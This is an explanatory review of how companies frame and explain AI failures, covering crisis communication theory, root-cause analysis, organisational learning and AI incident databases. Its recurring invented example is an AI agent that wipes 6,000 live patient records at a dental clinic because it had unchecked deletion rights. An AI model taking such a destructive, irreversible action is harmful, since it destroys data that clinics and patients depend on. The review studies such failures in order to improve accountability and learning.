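# How organisations explain AI failures, and whether those explanations help or hinder learning

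## What is an incident narrative, and what counts as learning from a failure?

An incident narrative is an organisation's account of what went wrong, in what order, why, and what the organisation will change. After an AI system fails, the first account usually comes from the company that built or ran it, which holds the logs, employs the engineers and has customers demanding an answer. Its account may be two lines to a reporter, a notice on a web page, or a postmortem, which is a written account of the failure, its causes and the planned fixes. Journalists, regulators and other companies start from that account, often before anyone outside the company has evidence of their own.

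Two research traditions study such accounts. Scholars of crisis communication study what organisations say after a failure and how the choice of response affects their reputation. Accident researchers, who have mostly studied medicine, aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries, ask whether people find out enough about one failure to prevent the next. An account can do well by one standard and badly by the other. For example, a statement that calms customers within a day may contain nothing that helps engineers at other companies prevent a similar failure.

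### Incidents and near misses

The most official definition of an AI incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines it as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Because the definition covers use as well as malfunction, a system that works as its designers intended can still cause an incident.

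"Indirectly" is a broad term. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, narrows it with a practical test for its editors. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts an AI system as "implicated" unless the specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without it. The guide adds that an implicated system need not be the sole or even the main cause, and that developers, deployers, operators and users may all share responsibility.

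A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, alongside events that did harm, and note that no consensus definition of an AI incident existed as of July 2025. Atherton and McGregor also include near misses but define them more narrowly. If a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, they record a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, they usually do not, because a built-in safeguard worked. This is a sensible way to keep an archive manageable, but it is less helpful to somebody who wants to know how often the safeguard is needed.

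Accident researchers value near misses because they can study the causes before anyone is hurt. Cook, a physician who studied medical accidents, observes in the short treatise *How Complex Systems Fail* that reviews after an accident nearly always find a history of "proto-accidents" that came close to the same result.

### One deletion, three accounts

In an invented case, a company sells appointment software to dental clinics. The software includes an AI agent, an AI model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps. A receptionist tells the agent to clear out the old entries, meaning some test records left over from the installation. The agent deletes 6,000 live patient records.

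Several things made this possible. A faulty installation script had stamped the live records with the same early date as the test ones. The agent had permission to delete anything in the clinic's account, and nobody had to confirm its deletions. The last usable backup was nine days old. Eight months earlier, an engineer had proposed a confirmation step, but managers had rejected it because it made the product look slow in demonstrations. The scenario is plausible, since Wei and Heim's list of recent harms includes a general-purpose AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

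The company now has to say something and choose what to stress. Communication researchers call that choice a frame. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) described framing as picking out certain parts of a situation and making them more "salient", by which he meant easier to notice, understand and remember. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news, which picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as their source, condemned them as aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. One text need not do all four, but the deletion example shows how easily they occur together.

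| Account | Problem | Cause | Moral judgment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User error | A customer gave a vague instruction | The receptionist's wording | Customers should take care with powerful tools | A warning, a help page, training for clinics |
| Software bug | Live records carried the wrong date | A fault in the installation script | An honest technical slip | Correct the script, restore the backup |
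| Management decision about permissions | The agent could erase a customer's data unasked | Managers granted broad deletion rights and rejected a confirmation step | The company put a smooth product ahead of its customers' data | Narrower permissions, human confirmation, deletions that staff can reverse |

Everything in the table's causal column is true, but the accounts differ in what they leave out, and Entman held that omissions may guide an audience as much as what a text includes. The remedies are not equally effective. Training might prevent the next vague instruction, and a corrected script will prevent the next wrong date, but neither helps if the agent misreads a clear request. Narrower permissions and a confirmation step limit the damage whatever the agent's reason for deleting. The permissions account is still incomplete, because a company that acted on it alone would leave wrong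 dates in its database, where they could disrupt appointment reminders or billing.

To show how much framing can sway people, Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred the programme that would certainly save 200 over a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When the options were described in terms of deaths, only 22 percent chose the same certain option, now worded as 400 people dying. Wording alone had a large effect, but the subjects knew only what the text told them, which makes them much more like newspaper readers or customers than engineers who can check the logs. Entman also concedes that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced anyone.

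A frame also affects who has to answer for the failure. Resodihardjo (2023), in *Blame Games*, a review of research on how officials and organisations handle blame, reports Brändström and Kuipers's argument that when people see a crisis as a one-off, blame tends to fall on someone at the operational level, and when they see it as a symptom of something larger, attention moves up to the strategic or political level. So if the software company calls the deletion "an isolated incident", it is making a claim about frequency, but it is also steering attention away from the managers. The frame can also limit a formal inquiry, because the wording of the terms of reference determines what the inquiry will examine, as Resodihardjo points out. For example, an inquiry into "the customer's instruction of 4 March" would not examine the rejected proposal.

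### Triggers, contributing factors and the trouble with root causes

The trigger of an accident is the event that sets it off, here the receptionist's request. Contributing factors are the conditions that let the trigger do harm or made the harm worse: the wrong dates, the broad permissions, the missing confirmation step and the old backup. A root cause is supposed to underlie all of these. The hospital study *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* defines it in the usual way, as the element that, if corrected, would prevent similar incidents.

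*Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* describes a common way to look for a root cause, which is to ask "why" up to five times. Why did the clinic lose its records? The agent deleted them. Why could it? It had permission. Why did it have permission? Managers wanted it to finish tasks without interruption. Why did they want that? Interruptions hurt sales. This chain is plausible, and it reaches a decision that somebody can change. But if the second answer had been that the records carried the wrong date, the same procedure would have led through the installation script to a shortage of testers, and the investigators would have believed just as sincerely in a different root cause.

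Cook considers this a defect of the whole idea and calls attributing a failure to a root cause "fundamentally wrong". Complex systems have many layers of defence, so a serious failure needs several faults at once, each necessary but not sufficient alone. In the invented case, a correct date, a confirmation step or tighter permissions would each have saved the records, and the facts don't single out one fault as the root. Cook says people still look for a root cause because they have a social and cultural need to blame something specific and local.

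Practice in hospitals, where the method is widespread, gives this criticism some weight. In Hong Kong's public hospitals, *Our first review* found that about 46 percent of the root causes named in official analyses concerned staff behaviour, such as lapses of concentration. In England, the health service's new framework for responding to patient safety incidents drops both the five whys and root-cause analysis as too simple and linear, according to Surgeons' News' *Setting high standards* (2024). NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* is mandatory for services under the standard NHS contract. Staff in one interview study, *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care*, all judged the newer, system-wide investigations more robust, but their views do not establish that fewer patients come to harm.

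Root-cause analysis can be defended. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2016), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, point out that the name covers a range of approaches and tools, so a judgement about one may not apply to the others. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* concludes that the method can improve safety when organisations carefully choose and carry out the specific process. Much of the disagreement is about the word "cause" being singular. If root-cause analysis means an inquiry that goes past the immediate trigger to the conditions and decisions that made the failure possible, it can find several causes as easily as one, and Cook's objection is much weaker.

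Early closure is the opposite habit of treating an explanation as settled before anyone has investigated the causes. *A Tale of Two Stories* (Cook and Woods, 1998) describes how this happens in medicine. In the "first story" of an accident, people look back from the bad outcome, find someone who should have noticed something, blame "human error" and stop. In the "second story", they investigate for longer and find the weaknesses in the wider system, along with the ways in which staff had been working around them. An early explanation can still be true, and the receptionist did give a vague instruction. The company can also act fast without closing early if it switches the agent off within the hour and keeps asking why it had those permissions. Ordinary discomfort may be enough to make people stop investigating. The software essay *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) remarks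 that engineers who are uneasy about failure want to get the investigation over with.

### What would count as learning

The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön introduced the standard terms for how organisations learn in the 1970s. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects an error within its existing goals and rules, while in double-loop learning it changes the goals or rules. The usual illustration of single-loop learning is a thermostat, which switches the heating on when a room falls below 20 degrees but cannot evaluate whether 20 is the right setting.

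Correcting the installation script is single-loop learning, which is useful because most errors need nothing more. Double-loop learning would mean the company giving up its rule that the agent should finish every task without interrupting the customer. The two can look alike from outside for a while. A confirmation step on the delete command might be a patch or the first result of a new policy, and the difference will show when the company builds its next feature, such as one that lets the agent issue refunds. *What is Double-Loop Learning?*, an article on leadership education, notes that strongly held assumptions make this kind of learning difficult and even threatening, as it would be for the managers who rejected the confirmation step.

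A sentence such as "we have learned from this" is not evidence of either kind. Changes to decisions, written rules and spending are easier to check. A company may withdraw the agent's deletion rights, delay a launch or change the rule about who can approve such rights. It may also pay for hourly backups or hire testers, and spending is perhaps the hardest sign to fake. Not every response to an incident shows learning. Atherton and McGregor count any concrete action taken because of an incident as an "incident response", including compensation, but a refund to the clinic could leave every cause in place. Some remedies are also weaker than others. In a review of 302 hospital analyses that *It's time to step it up* cites, Kellogg and colleagues found that most of the solutions were training, process changes and reinforcement of existing policy, all of which count as weak.

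Organisations can also learn from each other's failures. Perset and colleagues give this as a main reason for a common reporting format, which could help policymakers and organisations learn from harms that others have already identified. A second software company that reads about the deletion and checks its own agent's permissions has learned something without losing any records. But it needs to have read the permissions account, because the user-error account would have given it no reason to check.

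Fewer repeat incidents ought to be the most persuasive sign that an organisation has learned, but they are also the easiest to misread. Cook argues that an identical accident is already extremely unlikely, because the mixture of hidden faults in a system keeps changing. A company can therefore truthfully announce that the same thing has never happened again, even if it has learned nothing. A better measure is how often different incidents have similar causes. The AI Incident Database has a category close to this, the "variant", which is a distinct incident involving the same system and substantially similar causes and harms. Counts of variants also need careful interpretation. The count may stay flat despite an improvement if the number of agents in use doubles, and it may fall while the problem gets worse if customers stop reporting.

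### Three uses of a public statement

A public statement about a failure can protect the organisation's reputation, warn others who face the same danger, or record the causes. One statement can sometimes do all three, and a frank account may well earn a company some trust, but each purpose requires different content and timing. To protect its reputation, the software company would stress that one clinic was affected and that service is back to normal. A warning has to go out quickly, while the facts are still incomplete, and be specific enough to worry other companies whose agents have deletion rights. A record of causes takes months to produce and must include the rejected confirmation step, the detail that the company's lawyers and press office would most like to leave out.

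The conflict also affects the people who supply the facts. Resodihardjo notes that learning requires people to feel safe discussing what went wrong, and that those who fear dismissal will say less. Wei and Heim write that reporting systems rarely serve both safety learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite design choices. For example, a voluntary scheme for sharing lessons will fail if the people who report to it expect fines. They suggest building separate systems for separate goals. For the deletion, that would mean a notice to customers on the first day, a technical warning to other companies within the week, and a later account of the causes from people whose jobs do not depend on its conclusions.

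## What does crisis communication theory predict an organisation will say?

Two theories dominate the study of crisis communication. Image repair theory, by the communication scholar William Benoit, lists the things an accused organisation can say. Situational crisis communication theory, by W. Timothy Coombs, gives rules for choosing among them. The theories predict what a company will say only to the extent that its press office wants to protect the company's reputation and knows how to. In practice, organisations use denial and self-praise more often than Coombs advises.

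### Benoit's catalogue

In *Image repair discourse and crisis communication*, Benoit (1997) argues that a failure threatens an organisation's image only if people whose opinion matters to the organisation believe that it was responsible for an act and that the act was offensive. He writes that "perceptions are more important than reality", although real innocence can help a defence.

An organisation's responses fall into five families: it can deny responsibility, evade it, try to make the act seem less bad (reducing offensiveness), try to undo the act (corrective action), or confess and ask forgiveness (mortification). The table applies all five to the invented case of the dental software company and its deleted records.

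| Family | Sub-type | What the company might say |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Simple denial | Our agent deleted nothing |
| | Shifting the blame | The receptionist told it to |
| Evading responsibility | Provocation | We cut back on backups because the clinic had stopped paying |
| | Defeasibility (lack of information or control) | Nobody could have known that the dates were wrong |
| | Accident | It was a mishap |
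| | Good intentions | We built the agent to save busy staff time |
| Reducing offensiveness | Bolstering | Clinics have trusted us for twenty years |
| | Minimisation | Only one clinic lost data |
| | Differentiation | This was a loss of data, not a leak |
| | Transcendence | Agents like ours give dentists more time with patients |
| | Attacking the accuser | The clinic is angling for a refund |
| | Compensation | The clinic will get a year's free subscription |
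| Corrective action | Repair, prevention or both | We have restored the backup and corrected the script |
| Mortification | | We were wrong to give the agent these powers. Please forgive us |

Benoit classifies statements by what they do for the speaker, so true and false minimisations belong to the same category. In this scheme, falsehood matters mainly because it can backfire. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, Exxon's chairman praised the company's clean-up as swift and competent, but newspapers reported otherwise. An Exxon official said that the company had counted 300 dead birds, when Alaska had collected tens of thousands. Benoit thinks such claims may have damaged Exxon's credibility on everything else. Exxon also blamed the tanker's captain, but Benoit argues that the company shared the responsibility because it had hired him and given him the command. The same argument would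 apply to a company that blames its own AI agent.

AT&T did better after a breakdown of its long-distance service in New York. It first tried to shift the blame, then apologised and promised to spend billions on reliability. Benoit says a company at fault should probably admit it immediately, though an apology may invite lawsuits.

This advice comes from case studies, which can't show whether an apology would have helped Exxon after its oil spill. *Prescribing versus describing* reported the first experiment to compare all five families within a single crisis, in which a product had caused harm. Reducing offensiveness did more for the company's reputation than any of the others, including mortification and corrective action, which conflicts with the advice to confess.

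### Coombs's rules

Coombs wanted rules supported by experiments, and based them on attribution theory, the psychological study of how people explain events. The more responsibility people assign to an organisation for a crisis, the worse they think of it, the less they intend to buy from it and the more they complain about it to others. Coombs therefore advises managers to estimate how much responsibility the public will assign and choose a response that accepts about that much. Coombs sets out the procedure in the Institute for Public Relations' *Crisis management communications*.

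An organisation must put safety before its reputation by first telling people at risk how to protect themselves. It must also express sympathy to victims and tell them what it is doing about the problem. The software company would tell every clinic to switch off the agent and check its backups. In some crises this base response is enough.

The manager then places the crisis in one of three clusters, according to how much responsibility people assign to the organisation. They assign hardly any in the victim cluster, which includes natural disasters, false rumours, workplace violence and product tampering. They assign a little in the accidental cluster, which includes failures of equipment or technology and "challenges", Coombs's term for critics' accusations that the organisation is behaving improperly. They assign a lot in the preventable cluster, which includes accidents and defects caused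 by human error, and cases where managers put people at risk or broke the law.

The manager then looks at the organisation's history. A similar crisis in the past, or a reputation for treating people badly, raises the threat by one step, so an accident at a company with a bad record calls for the response normally suited to a preventable crisis.

Coombs groups the responses by how much responsibility they accept:

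- Deny responses are attacking the accuser, denying that there is a crisis, and scapegoating.
- Diminish responses are the excuse (we did not intend it, or could not control it) and the justification (the damage is smaller than it looks).
- Rebuild responses are compensation and apology, and an apology in this strict sense accepts full responsibility.
- Bolstering responses only supplement the others. The organisation reminds people of its past good works, praises those who helped, or presents itself as a victim too.

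The base response is enough for a victim crisis if the organisation has a clean record. An excuse or a justification suits an accident with a clean record, or a victim crisis with a bad one. Anything worse needs compensation or an apology, and denial is best kept for rumours and challenges. Summaries often simplify this to one type of response per cluster. For example, a table in *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication* (Choi, 2024) lists the deny responses beside the victim cluster. Taken literally, this would mean that a company should respond to a natural disaster, such as an earthquake, by denying it happened.

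AI failures are hard to classify because, as Choi points out, they may involve both a malfunction, which suggests an accident, and a flaw in design or oversight, which suggests human error. The invented deletion involved both a faulty script and the rejection of an engineer's proposal for a confirmation step. But in Coombs's theory, managers choose a response based on how journalists and other outsiders define the crisis, and nobody outside the company knows about the proposal. If outsiders accept the term "software bug", the deletion counts as an accident and an excuse is enough. If a journalist later found the proposal, the correct response would become an apology.

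The matching rules have mixed support. In *When to Say What During Crisis Situations*, Claeys, Cauberghe and Leysen had 316 consumers each read about one of three types of crisis and one of three types of response. Preventable crises damaged reputation most, as Coombs would expect, and rebuild responses helped it most. However, the experiment found no significant support for the theory's core claim that the best response depends on the type of crisis.

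### One statement, clause by clause

Reassurance tells people that the harm is limited and the problem is under control, which combines Benoit's strategies of minimisation and corrective action. Benoit remarks that people often want to know whom to blame but find it more reassuring to hear that the problem has been dealt with. A cooperation narrative emphasises the organisation's work with the victim, the authorities or outside experts. This is mostly bolstering, because it makes the organisation look good by association. It is corrective action only if the joint work repairs or prevents harm.

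Benoit's table lists blame-shifting separately, and Coombs's list includes it as scapegoating. Because Coombs defines a scapegoat as somebody outside the organisation, blame placed on an employee or on the machine fits better under "excuse", where the company admits that the event was its own but says that it could not control it.

Here is what the software company might put out on the second day, with a coding for each clause.

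| Clause | Benoit | Coombs |
|---|---|---|
| "We are sorry for the disruption at one of our clinics." | Resembles mortification but confesses nothing | Sympathy, part of the base response |
| "After an ambiguous request from a user," | Shifting the blame | Scapegoat |
| "our AI assistant unexpectedly removed some records." | Defeasibility, with minimisation in "some" | Excuse |
| "No other customer lost data," | Minimisation | Justification |
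| "and we have restored most of the files." | Corrective action (repair) | News of corrective action, part of the base response |
| "We are working closely with the clinic, whose staff have been superb, and with independent experts." | Bolstering | Ingratiation, meaning praise for those involved |
| "We have also published new guidance on wording requests." | Corrective action (prevention) | News of corrective action |

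The coding involves some judgement, and another reader might code "unexpectedly" as accident. Apart from the scapegoating, the statement is close to what Coombs recommends for an accident at a company with a clean record, but it lacks the most urgent item, a warning to the other clinics that use the same agent. It also doesn't mention the agent's permissions or the rejected confirmation step. Coding only the clauses in the statement does not capture either omission.

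### Telling the bad news first

An organisation "steals thunder" when it breaks the news of its own failure before anyone else can. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments on the tactic with 1,573 people, mostly Canadian undergraduates. In the main experiment, 201 students read about an anti-corruption politician whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. They rated the politician's trustworthiness at 3.8 on a nine-point scale when an oversight committee revealed this, and at 4.8 when the politician did. The rating rose to 5.6 if the politician also explained the decision to come forward, and 5.7 with an account of how the team had discovered the problem.

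The gains in trust were small across all six experiments, but they also appeared when the wrongdoer was a doctor who had failed to care properly for a patient. The added explanations contained no substantive new facts about the wrongdoing, and the ratings did not depend on whether the wrongdoer had done anything to repair the harm. The experiments extend earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that specific detail about the wrongdoing improves the effect, so being frank can benefit the speaker. A speaker can apparently get some of the same benefit by talking about the confession instead.

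Companies may differ from politicians and doctors. *Crisis response and crisis timing strategies, two sides of the same coin* (Claeys and Cauberghe, 2012) found that an organisation's choice of response affected its reputation only when somebody else had broken the news. A company that discloses a failure first therefore has no reputational reason to choose between an excuse and a full account. In *Should the shady steal thunder*, an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, organisations with a good reputation were trusted more after disclosing early than organisations with a bad one. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that early disclosure worked when the audience was not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade.

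### An apology for a biased recruiting tool

Choi ran an experiment much closer to an AI incident. Of the 656 adults in the United States who took part, 532 passed the attention checks. Participants read about a fictitious company, Hexxa, and rated it. They then learned that its AI recruiting tool favoured male candidates, which closely resembles the 2018 story about Amazon's hiring tool. Next, they read one of three responses. Hexxa either denied ever having used the tool to evaluate candidates, made the excuse that the results did not match its values and that it had not meant to discriminate, or admitted the problem and promised to find a solution. Each response expressed a lot of concern for other people, a little or none, which made nine versions. Participants then rated Hexxa again.

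Hexxa's reputation on a seven-point scale was 5.0 after the apology, 4.2 after the excuse and 3.8 after the denial, though the excuse and the denial did not differ significantly. PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis* describes an earlier paper by Choi in which denial was the least effective response and the apology and the excuse did not differ significantly, so it is not clear how much an excuse helps. Expressing concern also helped, with reputation averaging 4.7 when the message expressed a lot of it and 3.9 when it expressed none.

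Among people who read the apology, Hexxa's reputation even rose, from 4.0 before they learned about its biased tool to 5.0 afterwards. Part of this must be an effect of the set-up, since nobody had any opinion of Hexxa until a few minutes earlier. The apology also came with a promise to fix the tool, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Apologies probably have limits outside the laboratory, since accommodating responses have been ineffective in extreme crises that cause moral outrage, according to *Exploring the effects of accepting responsibility and stealing thunder*.

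### What the ratings leave out

Choi's participants answered sixteen questions about their relationship with Hexxa, five about its reputation and three about whether they would speak well of it or recommend it. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues measured trustworthiness, expertise and credibility. A company could score well on all of these scales without knowing why its system failed.

This matters because audiences also give good ratings to organisations that have not found the cause. In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) showed 586 people in the United States a news story about a fictitious airline whose chatbot had failed, followed by a statement in which the airline blamed its customers. If the statement also expressed sympathy, the airline's reputation was rated 4.3 out of 7 whether the news story had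 blamed the customers or somebody else. The sympathy therefore protected the airline even when its explanation contradicted the news. The airline did not accept responsibility in any version of the statement, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether an apology would have done better.

Audiences have some defences against misleading explanations. Myroniuk (2026), in *Crisis communication of Big Tech firms during AI-related ethical scandals*, asked 389 people about responses by Google, OpenAI and Amazon. They rated OpenAI highest for trustworthiness, accountability and sincerity, but also suspected it most of ethics-washing, or talking about ethics for show. Exposure is a stronger defence, and Benoit warns against false claims because they may be exposed. Exxon's count of dead birds failed because Alaska had made its own. When an AI system fails, the company may hold the only logs, in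 which case outsiders cannot check its account.

Coombs (2008) divides crisis communication into managing knowledge, which means collecting and analysing information so that managers can make decisions, and managing stakeholders' reactions. Image repair and the matching rules belong to the second part, so it would be unfair to fault them for not doing more than that. In the guide for the Institute for Public Relations, Coombs also tells organisations to treat a crisis as a learning experience, although the lessons are mainly about managing crises better. Coombs adds that organisations are very bad at learning from crises because they cannot assess themselves honestly.

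Some researchers have begun to measure something closer to learning. In *No Excuses*, 534 people each judged one of 14 image repair strategies, and analysis of their answers produced five scales, including one named "learning". That scale is a useful addition, but it still measures an audience's impression of a message.

### The reply from renewal

Robert Ulmer, Matthew Seeger and Timothy Sellnow have an answer to this complaint. In a 2007 article on post-crisis communication, they argued that the field should look beyond blame and image to a "discourse of renewal", in which an organisation treats a crisis as a chance to rebuild itself. Learning from the failure is one of the theory's four elements. The others are ethical communication, a focus on the future instead of the past, and leaders whose words move people to act. By this standard, the software company's statement is a poor response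 however well it calms customers, because it offers a lesson for them but none for the company.

This is a real improvement, but its focus on the future can discourage organisations from looking back at what went wrong. Renewal theorists want organisations to spend less effort arguing about fault, which is sensible when the argument is about image. But a leader who announces a fresh start in the first week may also end the search for causes. The theory's best-known case is Malden Mills, a Massachusetts textile company whose owner promised after a fire in 1995 to rebuild the factory and keep paying the workers. People rightly admired the promise, but he could have made it without knowing how the fire began.

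Much of the support for renewal comes from case studies of this kind, so, as with Benoit's advice, nobody knows how the organisations would have fared with a different response. The theory still gives outsiders a better question to ask. If the software company announced a new era of safe AI agents, outsiders could ask what it had learned about its old ones, and a company that had learned something would have to mention the confirmation step.

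## What do companies say when their AI fails?

Researchers have coded thousands of press reports to find out how companies respond when their AI systems fail. Few companies publish an account of their own accord. More often a spokesperson gives a journalist a sentence or two, sometimes pointing to a supplier or a customer. Companies in these reports commonly announce an investigation or a fix, and seldom explicitly deny the failure. Publicly traded American companies almost never mention a particular failure in their reports to investors. Nearly all of this evidence depends on journalists, who cover only some failures and print only some of what companies tell them.

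### Two early studies

Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures, the companies' responses and the media coverage. Several standard crisis communication strategies worked for AI failures, but others tended not to. Prahl and Goh also noticed a newer strategy, in which companies take advantage of uncertainty about who is accountable for an AI system. For example, if a delivery firm's chatbot misinforms a customer, the firm can blame the developer, the developer can blame the firm's settings, and both can blame the customer's question. These 23 cases show that companies use this strategy, but not how well it works, because a minor failure may get kinder coverage whatever the company says.

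*A phenomenological perspective on AI ethical failures* (Wen and Holweg, 2023) compares four companies that faced very similar criticism. Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Google all sold or developed facial recognition, and critics accused them of invading privacy, producing biased results or enabling abuse. Wen and Holweg collected 166 media reports from 2010 to 2020 and 48 company documents, using an internet archive to find statements the companies had since deleted. They grouped the statements and actions into themes, then used the themes to identify one overall strategy for each company.

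Amazon deflected criticism. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union revealed that Amazon was marketing its Rekognition service for identifying suspects. A petition with 150,000 signatures and a protest by Amazon employees followed. Amazon replied that any intrusion depended on how customers used the technology. It set out responsibilities for the police, and when researchers at MIT found bias in the system, it attributed the result to misuse. IBM tried to improve its technology, with software to detect bias and a more diverse set of training faces. Microsoft sought validation from an outside ethics audit and called for government regulation. Wen and Holweg describe Google's approach as pre-emption, or getting ahead of the critics.

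Assigning one strategy to each company may be too simple. IBM also withdrew developers' public access to a face detection tool, which Wen and Holweg count as improvement, although it looks more like a retreat. Companies also change strategy. During the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, most technology companies either stopped their facial recognition projects or promised not to sell the technology to the police, so companies that had given very different explanations made fairly similar decisions. Wen and Holweg also compared share prices and the tone of news coverage in the four weeks before and the four weeks after the first critical report. They found a brief backlash and no significant lasting effect, though eight weeks is hardly long enough to show one.

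### How the AI Incident Database works

Most of the later studies draw on the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor started with support from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups. The idea came from aviation, where shared accident records help the industry avoid repeating accidents. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) describes an initial collection of more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press, in which all reports of one event share an incident number. Incident 3, for example, grouped 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8. The database held more than 750 incidents by the time of *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and in September 2026 the incident numbers on its home page reached 1697.

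Anybody can submit a report through a web form. An editor then decides whether it describes a new event or one already in the archive, writes a neutral summary of about 500 characters, and names the alleged developer, deployer and victims. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to record allegations in cautious language, without ruling on every factual claim. This is reasonable, because the archive has no power to inspect anything. An air accident investigator can examine the wreckage and the flight recorders, whereas an editor usually has a newspaper article. If the reporter never learned why the system failed, the record won't contain the cause either.

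The choice of incidents is skewed as well. Journalists prefer events that are surprising or controversial. Only a small fraction of their stories reach the database, and almost all of those are in English. A handful of people have each submitted hundreds of reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and suspected that the number partly reflects what a small team of editors had looked for. Editors' searches may also explain why the newest entries on the home page in September 2026 included a 2022 news story about a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to track his wife, close to a new report of a similar case in California.

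These habits make it risky to rely on incident counts. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count can rise simply because journalists have become more interested. They searched the database for chatbot conversations with American users in which the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Two entries matched for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries described one person each, but the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some of them bundled many cases. One of those drew on OpenAI's statement about its users. A company that publishes such a figure can therefore look far worse in a count than a rival that doesn't.

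Incident records also reflect how reporters frame a failure. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) gives the example of Amazon's biased recruiting tool. Some news reports blamed sexist input data, while others wrongly presented this kind of software as better than human judgement. The AI Incident Database at least keeps such competing reports together under one number. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, a largely automated tracker, takes its headline and summary from whichever outlet has the most web traffic, so its summary of an event reflects one newsroom's framing. If that newsroom relied on the company for the cause, the summary repeats the company's explanation.

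### Official responses are rare

The database's founders hoped that companies would fill in the missing causes themselves. Since 2023 its editors have tagged reports that contain a "response", which they originally defined as a public, official statement from somebody allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. To test how well this had worked, Richards and colleagues downloaded all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025 and sorted the incidents by the kind of victim and by whether the developer and deployer were known. They read all 638 reports about the 48 incidents that had at least one tagged response.

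Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. Some of the others quoted a company answering a journalist or a regulator, and the company often blamed a user or a third party. When critics accused Sports Illustrated of publishing articles by invented, AI-generated authors, its publisher said that a supplier had provided the articles and given assurances that humans wrote them. When a system for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could adapt it to their own practice. Many of the remaining responses came from people who had no part in the failure, such as victims, parents and politicians.

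Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable responsible party does not reliably lead to accountability. In 45 percent of all incidents, the same organisation had developed and deployed the system, so it should be clear who ought to respond. Yet these incidents made up only 33 percent of those with a response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9 percent of the database but 29 percent of those with a response. One involved fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey high school, and its 21 tagged responses record how parents, the school, the police and legislators reacted.

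The comparison is weaker than it looks. If nobody knows who developed or deployed a system, the tagged responses can't be from the developer or deployer, so the high share for deepfakes reflects public outrage rather than corporate candour. The percentages also come from only 48 incidents, so 33 percent is about 16 incidents and 29 percent is about 14. A simpler count supports the conclusion better. Both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5 percent of the database, or nearly 690 incidents, yet the editors had tagged only five official responses. Five is probably an undercount, because editors tag what people submit and would miss a postmortem on a company's website if nobody sent it in.

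Outside pressure seems to matter more than whether the company is known. Seven of the incidents with responses involved users harmed by a company that had both developed and deployed the system. In three of these, the authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data protection law. In the other four, the responses were mostly insubstantial. Richards and colleagues also tentatively suggest that organisations get better answers than individuals do. Microsoft offered a blog post after its chatbot Tay produced offensive messages, but opened a formal inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. These are only two incidents, so the pattern needs checking against more.

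### What counts as a denial?

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that relied less on human readers. It used 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, another public repository of AI incidents and controversies, with one news article for each entry. A language model, GPT-5-mini, listed the actions that people or organisations had reportedly taken after the incident, and found some in about 6,900 articles. It then gave 6,893 entries up to five labels each from a list of 32, which covers actions by courts and regulators as well as companies.

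The label for denial and defensive actions appears 288 times, on 3.3 to 4.4 percent of the classified entries in each source. The label for investigating an incident appears 2,250 times, almost eight times as often. How encouraging this is depends largely on what a label counts.

The model could apply each label only once per entry. A company that denied responsibility five times in one article therefore adds one to the total, while an incident that appears in all three repositories can add three. Under the written rules, the denial label applies only when a responsible party publicly rejects responsibility, denies the harm or refuses to act, or when an article explicitly reports stonewalling. But the model was given only the label's name, not the rules. In one case it applied the label because a company's AI executive had told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you," which is dismissive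 but not a denial.

Popchanovska and colleagues checked the labels by having two people independently label 300 entries. The model agreed with each person more closely than the two agreed with each other. Both people had the same list of label names without definitions, so the check shows that humans and the model understood the names in similar ways, not that they followed the definitions. In a separate check of the earlier extraction step, another language model judged 87 percent of the extracted actions to be faithful to the articles.

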